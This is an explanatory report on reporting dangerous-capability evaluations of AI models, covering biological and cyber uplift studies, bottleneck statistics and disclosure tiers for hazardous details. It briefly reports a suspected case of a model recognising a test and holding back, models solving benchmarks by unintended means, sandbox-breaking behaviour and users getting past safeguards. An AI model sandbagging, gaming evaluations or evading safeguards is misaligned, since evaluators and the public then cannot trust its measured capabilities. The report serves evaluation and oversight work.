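# Reporting dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models without publishing hazardous details

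## What the reports are for and why some details are withheld

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power station's control system. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests and publish the results alongside the model in a model report, which many of them call a model card or system card. They leave out some of the material behind the results because it would help someone who meant harm, so readers have to judge the safety claims on partial evidence.

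*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes an invented, partly redacted test question. It asks for a laboratory protocol to change one property of a pathogen, with the word "redacted" in place of the property and the pathogen's name. The rest of the question is legible, including the instruction to assume a high-containment laboratory with standard equipment. Labels giving the length of each omission replace almost all of the sample answer: four protocol steps of about 600 words, and three containment procedures of about 450. According to a closing note, the question is at the 54th percentile of the test for difficulty, and its level of technical detail is typical.

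A reader can learn from this that the test requires long written answers rather than multiple choice, that it assumes a professional laboratory, and that a high score requires roughly a thousand words of procedure. But the reader cannot tell whether the answer would work, whether the graders were right to score it highly, or whether the pathogen is relevant to the harm in question. The percentile compares the question's difficulty only with that of others in the same test, so a mid-ranked question would still be easy if the test were easy.

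### Basic terms

Forged concert tickets are a harmless way to illustrate the vocabulary. A threat model is a scenario that specifies who might cause harm, how, and which AI capability would help. For a concert hall, the scenario might be that an amateur copies tickets on a home printer and asks a chatbot how to imitate the hologram. The harmful pathway is the sequence of stages the forger must complete: obtain a genuine ticket, reproduce the artwork, imitate the hologram, and sell the copies. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers would ask the chatbot about holograms and have a print professional score the answers. The chatbot's developer would then publish the scores in its model report.

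Real threat models have the same parts. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample about a small group of people with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. They assume that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such people. The AI capability of concern is giving accessible, PhD-level advice on technique.

Uplift is how much better a person performs with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. Suppose a pathway has four stages, which a public report does not name, and a model makes a difference only at stage 3. Twenty people attempt that stage with a search engine and 4 succeed; another 20 attempt it with the model and 10 succeed. The success rate rises from 20% to 50%, so the measured uplift at stage 3 is 30 percentage points. A model that gives correct but easily found answers may produce no uplift, even if those answers look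 alarming on their own.

An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads to people who could misuse it. Printing a recipe for the hologram foil would create one. An attention hazard is a risk that arises from drawing attention to a promising route to harm, even without details. Forgers could learn where to spend their effort from a newspaper notice that the hall's hologram has become easy to copy, even if the notice contained no recipe. Redaction, the removal of specific content from a published document, works well for a recipe but does little when the finding itself would attract forgers.

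### Three kinds of evidence

Most of the evidence in model reports on biology comes from three methods: benchmarks, expert red-teaming and human uplift studies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier AI models, also groups these methods together in its *Issue Brief* on biological safety evaluations. A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions or tasks. It is easy to repeat and compare across models, but it doesn't measure what people manage to do with the answers. In expert red-teaming, specialists use open-ended sessions to test whether a model will give dangerous help, then report their judgement. A human uplift study is an experiment comparing people who have the model with people who do not, so it comes closest to testing the risk described in a threat model.

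Developers often use expert red-teaming, uplift trials and automated evaluations on the same model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports all three, including two uplift trials.

### Who relies on the reports

Governments need to know which threat a test addresses, what result would have caused concern, and what the developer concluded. McCaslin and colleagues argue that good documentation protects governments from both too much and too little caution, and gives them time to prepare defences. They need this information most when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, because the release is often irreversible. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ahead of a release that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model, partly to give the public and the security community advance notice of a possible shift.

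Other developers read the reports to learn which tests separated strong models from weak ones, and how much prompting and tooling the testers needed to bring out a model's full ability (called elicitation). Outside scientists want much of the same, along with the number of questions, the grading procedure and the scores of human experts, since without these they cannot tell a weak model from a weak test. Small changes to a test can matter. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into an open-ended one. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can make a test more useful, but outsiders can follow it only if the developer documents it.

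The general public needs a plain conclusion and some reason to believe it. Anthropic publishes short summaries for this purpose and refers readers to the full system card for more information. One summary, for instance, states that Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. Few people will read the full card, so the public's confidence depends on someone competent having read it. The public therefore also benefits from the scientists having access to the details.

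The details that readers need to check a claim are often the ones that make it dangerous to publish. If the STREAM question named the pathogen, a virologist could judge whether the question was hard and relevant, but the name could also point a malicious reader towards a target. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that fuller disclosure builds trust and lets other researchers replicate a study, but may also increase the risk that the study was designed to measure.

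The overlap is only partial, however. Readers can learn a great deal about an evaluation's rigour from the number of questions, the graders' qualifications and the number of test runs without learning how to make a weapon. Worked answers, detailed procedures and specific weaknesses in a model are harder to report safely. For these, the Forum proposes disclosure tiers, which set what each class of recipient may see, while McCaslin and colleagues recommend an attestation, a published statement by an independent party that has seen the withheld evidence.

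### Four reasons for withholding

Misuse is the reason developers give most weight to when withholding details. In a review of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found unnamed actors trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to a news report carried by WDBO. The testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in November 2026, is an unusually clear example of withholding for this reason. Turner (2026) reproduces the company's account in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. Two leading experts in pandemic science used deliberately simple prompts to try to draw sensitive, non-public information about biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They worked in a secure setting and shared no details outside the testing group. OpenAI withheld the specific findings on attention-hazard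 grounds, because publishing them could draw attention to harmful biological insights. It released the experts' overall verdict that the model was weak at open-ended threat ideation.

That verdict is useful, but outsiders can do little with it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi suspects that the model recognised the test and held back. He has some grounds, since OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, but it remains a suspicion. The session records might help to settle it, but OpenAI has good reason not to publish them.

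Contamination, a more mundane concern, occurs when test questions or answers reach a model's training data, and a later score may then reflect memory instead of ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the company had trained on public test questions from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and replaced its published chart with scores from a semi-private set it had not trained on. Answers can also leak during testing. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered a score on a web-browsing benchmark from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more problems that the model had solved by unintended means. Some tests depend on secrecy from the start. Turner describes an OpenAI evaluation in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics had run but not yet published.

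Contamination justifies keeping most of a test set private. It does not justify hiding how many questions there were, or how the model scored.

The third reason for withholding details is to protect trade secrets. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that it would not require developers to reveal proprietary methods, and the Frontier Model Forum holds that privately built benchmarks may be too valuable to publish. The Forum's members have a commercial interest in that position, though that does not make it wrong. The reasons for withholding details tend to overlap. For example, the Forum recommends keeping private the specific data used to improve a model on a biological benchmark, citing misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards. Readers cannot tell which of these reasons led a developer to withhold something unless the developer explains.

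A developer may also withhold details to avoid the embarrassment of a poor result, a rushed test or a failed safeguard. Nobody defends this reason, but a redaction made for it looks the same as one made for public safety. Concealment has happened in other industries. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. McCaslin and colleagues cite both cases, along with a subtler version in AI, in which a developer reports results only for a model with its safeguards on, so that it appears less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. These examples don't show that current redactions hide embarrassing findings. Developers do publish unflattering results, and OpenAI disclosed in the GPT-6.2 card that the models' resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to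 defeat safeguards, had regressed in some respects. But readers need more than a developer's assurance to tell which redactions are made for safety.

### From model cards to reporting standards

The format goes back to the model cards of 2019, which gave developers a common way to report a model's basic details, performance and evaluation results. Dangerous capabilities took on a formal role later. In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to capability thresholds. By OpenAI's account, models at that time were still well short of the capabilities it now reports.

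Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* noted in May 2025 that, in practice, reports were often missing at launch, arrived months late or never appeared. Yet the evaluations had begun to affect releases. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 said the company could not rule out a concerning degree of uplift, and Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards. In August 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence the model could do so.

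Reporting guidance developed over the same period. STREAM appeared in 2025 after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. In 2026 the rules began to cover outside evaluators and redactions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, reviewed its own work against AEF-1, a standard for transparent outside assessments.

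Meanwhile the models have improved, so there is more to withhold. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of difficult questions from laboratory research, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The figure excludes questions the model refused and comes from a version with some safeguards disabled, so it reflects what the model knows rather than what an ordinary user could get from it. The same caution applies to Anthropic's newest model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company sells the same underlying model as Fable, which is open to all users and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards and which organisations can apply to use.

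Results on longer biological tasks are more mixed. Mythos 5.2 seems to save experts a good deal of time, but graders still consider the resulting plans poor. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, cites an exercise in which graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its second biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

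Cybersecurity ratings have risen faster. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models High, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model it rated Critical. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates both new models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

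Two results from November 2026 give a sense of how many software flaws AI models can find. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Because those flaws were already public, such a test can be contaminated unless the developer guards against it. The second result avoids this problem because OpenAI researchers used a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

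## Finding the stage at which a model helped

A single score, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, does not show where on a harmful pathway the model would help. To find out, evaluators divide the pathway into stages and compare how people perform with and without the model at each one. They focus on the bottleneck stage, where most attempts fail, because help at a stage that nearly everyone passes changes the outcome very little.

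### Dividing the pathway

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) divides making a biological threat into five broad stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote one research task for each stage, and every participant attempted all five. The tasks concerned different biological agents and processes so that nobody could combine the answers into one working plan. But this also means that each stage's result belongs to a different pathway, so multiplying the five together would not give the chance of completing any of them.

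Cybersecurity already had an established list of attack stages from the defence company Lockheed Martin. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) adopted its seven stages: reconnaissance (studying a target), weaponization (preparing malicious software), delivery (getting the software to the target), exploitation (using a flaw to run it), installation (creating a lasting foothold), command and control (controlling it from outside), and actions on objectives (stealing or damaging something).

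The Google DeepMind team studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. From these it chose seven common types of attack, including phishing and denial of service. To find the bottlenecks in each, it examined the security firm Mandiant's records of real breaches and asked experts to estimate what each stage had cost in past attacks.

Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck as a stage that presents significant hurdles to the attacker, and they count time, effort and knowledge as well as failures. This wider definition includes difficulties that a failure rate misses. For example, finding a previously unknown software flaw can take an expert months. If a model cut that to a week, but the expert would have succeeded anyway, an evaluation that counted only successes would show no uplift.

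Evaluators also have to decide how finely to divide the pathway. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help for novices in a physical laboratory. The trial modelled the route from a known genetic sequence to a virus, using a virus that does not cause disease. The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), virus production and RNA quantification. So few participants finished the harder tasks that the team also split four of the five into 22 smaller steps, to see how far people got before they failed.

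### Setting up the comparison

Evaluators should decide what counts as success at each stage before they see any results. OpenAI's graders scored accuracy from 1 to 10, where 10 meant successful completion, and the company treated 8 as the threshold for increased concern. A participant who missed a basic step lost the points for the more advanced steps that followed, so a fluent but unworkable answer could not score well.

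In a laboratory, the test can be physical. Hong and colleagues counted cell culture as a success only if enough cells stayed alive through three rounds of growth, and the staff who measured the samples did not know which group had submitted them. After the trial ended, the team lowered the threshold for virus production fivefold to allow for the small amounts of material it had given participants. The team did not yet know who had used the models, so it could hardly have chosen the change to favor either group.

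Every participant should also start each stage from the same point. Suppose participants had to pass stage 2 before attempting stage 3, and the model helped some weaker participants pass stage 2. The group with the model would then have more weak participants at stage 3, and the model could look useless there even if it helped every one of them. Evaluators can prevent this by giving everyone the correct result of the previous stage. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a similar set-up for simulated break-ins. When a model failed an intermediate step, the testers gave it the right answer and let it attempt the next step.

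Hong and colleagues managed this only in part. They supplied the DNA for virus production, so participants did not need to finish cloning first, but they still had to succeed at cell culture. Participants also chose which tasks to attempt, and some tasks opened later than others. The team warns that its results for individual tasks therefore do not cleanly isolate the effect of the models.

Starting all participants from the same point can hide a model's help with earlier stages. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The novices with models did better on seven. On the eighth, a virology design problem, they averaged 0.53, while those without models averaged 0.58. Everyone attempting that problem had been given the key scientific paper, and a model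 might have helped most with finding it. The result is even harder to interpret because the participants' instructions were missing a section and the models refused some requests.

The comparison group should have everything except the model. In the laboratory trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to groups. Both groups could use search engines, scientific databases, textbooks and video sites, but the researchers blocked AI tools for the comparison group at the network level.

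Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) instead compares an early version of Beam with an existing model, Kimi K3. Novices used one or the other, under aliases that hid which was which, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Graders checked the plans for 14 features that a workable protocol should have. The trial was small, involved no laboratory work and found no statistically significant result. Its design measures what Beam adds to models that people can already get, which is relevant to whether releasing Beam increases the danger. It does not measure uplift over internet search, so the difference between the two models could be close to zero even if both helped a great deal.

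### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose evaluators have measured these success rates for the unnamed four-stage pathway discussed earlier, in which a model makes a difference only at stage 3.

| Stage | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Whole pathway | 0.048 | 0.12 |

The chance of completing the pathway is the product of the four rates. Without the model it is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.048, and with the model it is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12. The model multiplies this chance by 2.5, the same factor as at stage 3, but the absolute gain is about 7 percentage points over the whole pathway, compared with 30 at stage 3.

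The same 30-point gain would matter less at other stages. If the model had raised stage 1 from 0.6 to 0.9, overall success would have reached only 0.072. At stage 4, where 80% already succeed, perfect help could raise overall success by at most a quarter. Evaluators therefore look for the bottleneck, but whether they should name it publicly is a separate decision.

Twenty people per group is too few to estimate these figures precisely. The approximate 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies, runs from 0.02 to 0.58 for the difference at stage 3 and from 0.94 to 6.7 for the ratio. The first interval just excludes 0, which would mean no effect on the difference, while the second just includes 1, which would mean no effect on the ratio. The results differ because the intervals use different approximations, both of them rough in a sample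 this small. A developer could make the same data look conclusive or inconclusive by publishing only one of the intervals.

The table assumes one try at each stage. With five independent tries at stage 3, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67 without the model and 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97 with it, so the ratio falls to 1.4. If the other stages still allow only one try, stage 3 is no longer the bottleneck, since stage 2 has a success rate of 0.5. A person who can keep trying therefore needs the model less. But five tries by one person are rarely independent, because someone who has misunderstood the technique may fail in the same way each time. A threat model should include the number of tries the actor can make. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts over eight weeks, which would represent a patient actor better than a hurried one.

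Multiplying the pass rates assumes that passing one stage does not change the chance of passing the next. This assumption tends to fail with real people, because someone careful enough to pass one stage is more likely to pass another. In the invented example, if everyone able to pass stage 2 could also pass stage 1, half the group would pass both, but multiplication gives 30%.

The laboratory trial shows how large the error can be. The published differences and ratios imply that about 18% of the internet-only group completed molecular cloning and about 12% completed virus production. If the two were independent, about 2% would have completed both, but at least 6.6% did. The researchers had allowed for some of this when planning the trial. Their assumed rates for the three core tasks multiply to 13% for the internet-only group, but they expected 18.8% to complete all three because they assumed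 that success at cell culture and at virus production would be correlated. Evaluators can avoid such assumptions by sending participants through the whole pathway, but they then need many participants because so few reach the end.

Testing four stages gives four chances of a false positive. If the model helps nowhere and the evaluators accept a 5% risk of a false positive at each stage, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each stage must meet a threshold of 1.25%. The corrected interval for the difference at stage 3 runs from −0.06 to 0.66, which includes zero, so the evaluators can no longer rule out that the model had no effect. At the stricter threshold, they would need a little over 50 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the size observed.

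The correction makes it easier to miss a real effect, and OpenAI points out that in this field missing a danger may do far more harm than raising a false alarm. Evaluators can ease the problem by naming the suspected bottleneck before the study begins and making it the main test. They can still look at the other stages for leads to test in the next study.

### Results in biology

OpenAI's study tested GPT-4, so its results are now mostly of historical interest. Its 50 biology experts and 50 students all had internet access, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The model raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students. On the magnification and formulation tasks, it brought students up to the experts' baseline.

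None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study measured five outcomes on five tasks in two groups of people, and if the correction covered all fifty comparisons, the significance threshold for each would have been 0.1%. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone. The data therefore suggest weakly that GPT-4 helped, but don't show at which stage. OpenAI also came to doubt that information was the bottleneck, because dangerous material was easy to find online. The company thought that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was a likelier obstacle.

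Anthropic's 2025 trial for its Claude 4 models focused on acquisition planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, this result was one reason for the stricter safeguards on Opus 4.

These ratios are hard to use in the arithmetic above. A ratio of 2.53 could mean a rise from 10% to 25% or from 35% to 89%, and a better plan does not raise the chance of carrying it out by the same factor. The framework classes the ratios as descriptive. The smaller studies it lists were less alarming. A trial with 30 experts and Claude 3 found no significant uplift, and a laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence of any. Results from another laboratory trial, with five people in each group, tended to favour the group with AI, but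 the trial was too small to be conclusive.

The clearest positive result comes from a study done entirely on computers, in which Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. After statistical adjustment, access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models averaged 28%, compared with 5% for novices without them and 22% for experts without them.

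Hong and colleagues used models of about the same generation and found far less benefit in the laboratory. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The main outcome was completion of the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models completed it, compared with five of the 76 without.

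| Task | Difference in success, in percentage points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
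| Core sequence | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The biggest gain in percentage points came at cell culture, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% with only the internet. But cell culture was not the bottleneck. Most people failed at cloning and virus production, where the intervals are too wide to say whether the models helped or hindered.

Even the cell culture result is fragile. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the difference was statistically significant (P = 0.025). A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models made none. The team did not correct for testing four tasks, arguing that each reflects a distinct skill. That is reasonable for a reader who cares about cell culture in particular. But a reader searching the table for the stage at which the models helped is making several comparisons. Correcting for four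 tasks would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, which the result would miss.

The smaller steps are more informative. The group with models had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps, all except the final step of cloning. Chat records suggest why people got stuck there. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than the others, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Counting only finished tasks would show no benefit at cloning and would hide the fact that the models got people started faster but then misled many of them.

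The main outcome does not show that the models gave no help, because completion was so rare that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The interval for the core sequence extends to a ratio of 2.62, so the data cannot exclude the factor of 2.5 in the invented example. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

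A model may help experts work faster without helping them succeed. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes an Anthropic exercise in which people with PhDs who used Claude models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than those who had only the internet. Every protocol still contained an error serious enough to make the experiment fail. A pass-or-fail measure would therefore show no gain, though the cost measure that Google DeepMind uses in cybersecurity would show a considerable one.

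### Results in cybersecurity

Cyber evaluations usually test a model acting alone, so they show which stages of an attack it can carry out but not how much it would help a person. Rodriguez and colleagues gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. The model solved 11, most of them easy or of medium difficulty. Its success rate was 40% on operational security, which includes evading detection, 30% on developing malicious software, 11% on gathering information, and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities.

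The team judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That judgment is old, made well over a year before OpenAI first rated a model Critical in cybersecurity. The results across skills are still useful, because the model did best at evasion, which evaluators had studied less than exploitation. The test format may explain part of this pattern, since the researchers suggest that the evasion challenges depended less on long sequences of exact commands, which the model often got wrong. Because there was no comparison group of human attackers, the 40% also doesn't show whether an attacker would have needed the help.

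Meta tested its Code World Model and three other openly available models on ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training platform for security specialists. Each model had ten attempts at each machine, and the testers counted its best attempt. On average, the models completed 41% to 54% of the intermediate steps, but none fully took over any machine.

These results are consistent with each other because the testers supplied every step the model failed. Completing 54% of steps under those conditions does not mean the model got halfway through an attack unaided. If an attack had ten steps and the model had an independent 54% chance at each, it would complete all ten in one attempt about 0.2% of the time. Supplying the failed steps is a good way to learn which steps a model can do, but it overstates how far the model would get alone.

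### How attribution goes wrong

A benchmark score is easy to misread as uplift. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that every AI agent tested beat the median expert on three biology tasks, including writing code for laboratory robots and designing DNA fragments. The study measured what the agents could do, but it did not compare novices working with and without them. People may not get the same performance out of a model. On a molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices who could consult models averaged 25%.

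Papers can also misstate the size of an effect. *LLM Novice Uplift* says that people with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the phrase. The figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without models. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. The gap between the two measures widens as success becomes more common. In the invented example, a rise from 20% to 50% is a ratio of 2.5 but an odds ratio of 4.

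Most studies use a proxy task, a harmless task that needs much the same skill as a hazardous one. Researchers have little choice, because making the components of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times. But the proxy may leave out the hard part of the hazardous task. OpenAI's tasks tested access to information, not the ability to use it in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested laboratory skill, but they provided a fully equipped laboratory, left out acquiring materials and simplified the cloning.

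Evaluators can check some proxies directly. In three experiments, Liu and colleagues had a laboratory robot run scripts written by one OpenAI model, and the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequences. For that task at least, success on the computer carried over to the laboratory. Such checks matter because experts can badly misjudge what is difficult. When planning their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 58.5% of the internet-only group would succeed at cloning, about three times the share that did.

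Some stages have no results. Hindustan Times reported in 2026 that no study had assessed whether AI could help sustain production of a biological agent for long enough to weaponise it at scale. A table of results should show an untested stage as a gap, not a zero. If evaluators of the invented pathway had skipped stage 3, they could truthfully have reported no uplift at any stage they tested while missing the only stage that mattered.

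Weak elicitation by testers or participants makes a model look less helpful than it is. In the laboratory trial, participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although cell culture depends partly on judging how cells look. However, heavier users did no better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. Whether the short training is a flaw depends on the threat model, because four hours may be realistic for an opportunistic novice but far too little to represent someone who has spent months learning to use these systems well.

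Meta's tests raise the same problem for cybersecurity. The models had only basic tools, and the testers did not retrain them to remove safety behaviour, although anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to do so. One model, gpt-oss-120b, sometimes offered general strategies instead of carrying out the steps. Meta suggests that these partial refusals may have contributed to the model's score of zero on the hardest challenges in another cyber benchmark. A reader who saw only that score would attribute it to a lack of skill.

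Leaving safeguards on can also distort comparisons between groups of people. In OpenAI's study, the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. By one count, about 10% of student conversations contained a refusal or technical error, compared with 1% for experts, and some students spent considerable time trying to get around the restrictions. The experts' larger gain may therefore reflect their knowledge, the missing safeguards, or both. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's study cannot test that idea because the two groups differed in both expertise and safeguards.

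Users may also be able to bypass safeguards easily. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards.

A finding about a stage also applies only to the models that evaluators tested. Hindustan Times reported that four new frontier models with improved biological abilities came out in the six months it took Active Site, the non-profit behind the laboratory trial, to publish its results. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said the newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences, the weakness that had held participants back at cloning. Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026.

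## Deciding which details may be shared and with whom

Once evaluators find that a model helps at stage 3 of the invented pathway, they have to decide who may know the stage. The developer's safety team needs to know, and so does a government agency preparing defences. But if a public report named the stage, an attacker could learn where the model is worth using.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

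In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a preliminary scheme that sorts the contents of a biological evaluation into three disclosure tiers. The scheme is precautionary, so information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard. A dagger in the scheme's table marks items whose tier may depend on the result.

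| Tier | Who may see it | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific domain; high-level methods; methods for public benchmarks; participant profile; models tested†; task examples†; analysis methodology†; key high-level findings†; results on public benchmarks; study limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors | Fully specified threat models†; in-depth methods; detailed analysis and interpretation†; high-level model enhancements† |
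| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific model vulnerabilities†; training data; private datasets |

Under tier 1, a public report would give the research question, the general field, and the type of test. For a private benchmark, it would include one sample question with hazardous parts removed, like the redacted question in STREAM. It would describe the participants' knowledge of biology and experience with AI, explain how the evaluators calculated the results, and acknowledge weaknesses such as low statistical power. The findings would include the model's accuracy, the human baseline, and an overall risk level before and after safeguards.

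Tier 2 adds the full threat model, the detailed design of uplift studies, and the evaluators' view of what a proxy task implies about real harm. The Forum would keep even the threat model mostly private if the threat were severe enough. Many of the Forum's experts wanted developers to publish "model enhancements", which this report calls elicitation, but there was too little agreement to move them to tier 1. As a compromise, a developer might publish the number of hours spent on elicitation, or the general approach.

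Tier 3 contains details of how to exploit a particular model with a particular method. The Forum would allow wider sharing once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months, much as security researchers do with software flaws. A warning that some model is exploitable can go to tier 2 if it omits the model's name and the method.

Disclosure of 10 of the 18 items depends on what the evaluators find. Eight carry a dagger, and footnotes add the subfield and the participants, which a developer may describe more vaguely if the results are worrying. This leads to at least one conflict. The Forum recommends naming a tested model that is already on the market, so that outside security experts can help with any problem, but it recommends against naming a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A developer that finds such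 a weakness in a released model cannot follow both recommendations.

### Should openness depend on the result?

The Forum reports that some experts want developers to share more details when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. These experts argue that outsiders need the details to test the claim, and that the details are less likely to help anyone cause harm because evaluators have already checked that the capability is absent. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, however, the developer may publish little beyond the overall risk level.

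The need for outside checking is the stronger of these arguments. A low score can result from poor prompting or a refusal instead of a lack of skill. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes this as a general difference between safety research and other AI research, since safety researchers have to show that something will not happen even when people try to make it happen. Wrongly claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability is also worse than wrongly claiming that it has one, because the first mistake can lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards.

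The argument that the details are harmless is weaker, because it is fairly convincing for the model's failed answers but doesn't apply to the test itself. A question that names a pathogen points readers to that pathogen whatever the model scored. A detailed threat model published with a weak AI model's results will still be available when stronger AI models arrive. A developer claiming that its model lacks a dangerous capability should be especially open about the rigour of the test, including the elicitation effort, the number of runs and the scores of human experts. But it has no more reason than anyone else to publish hazardous questions.

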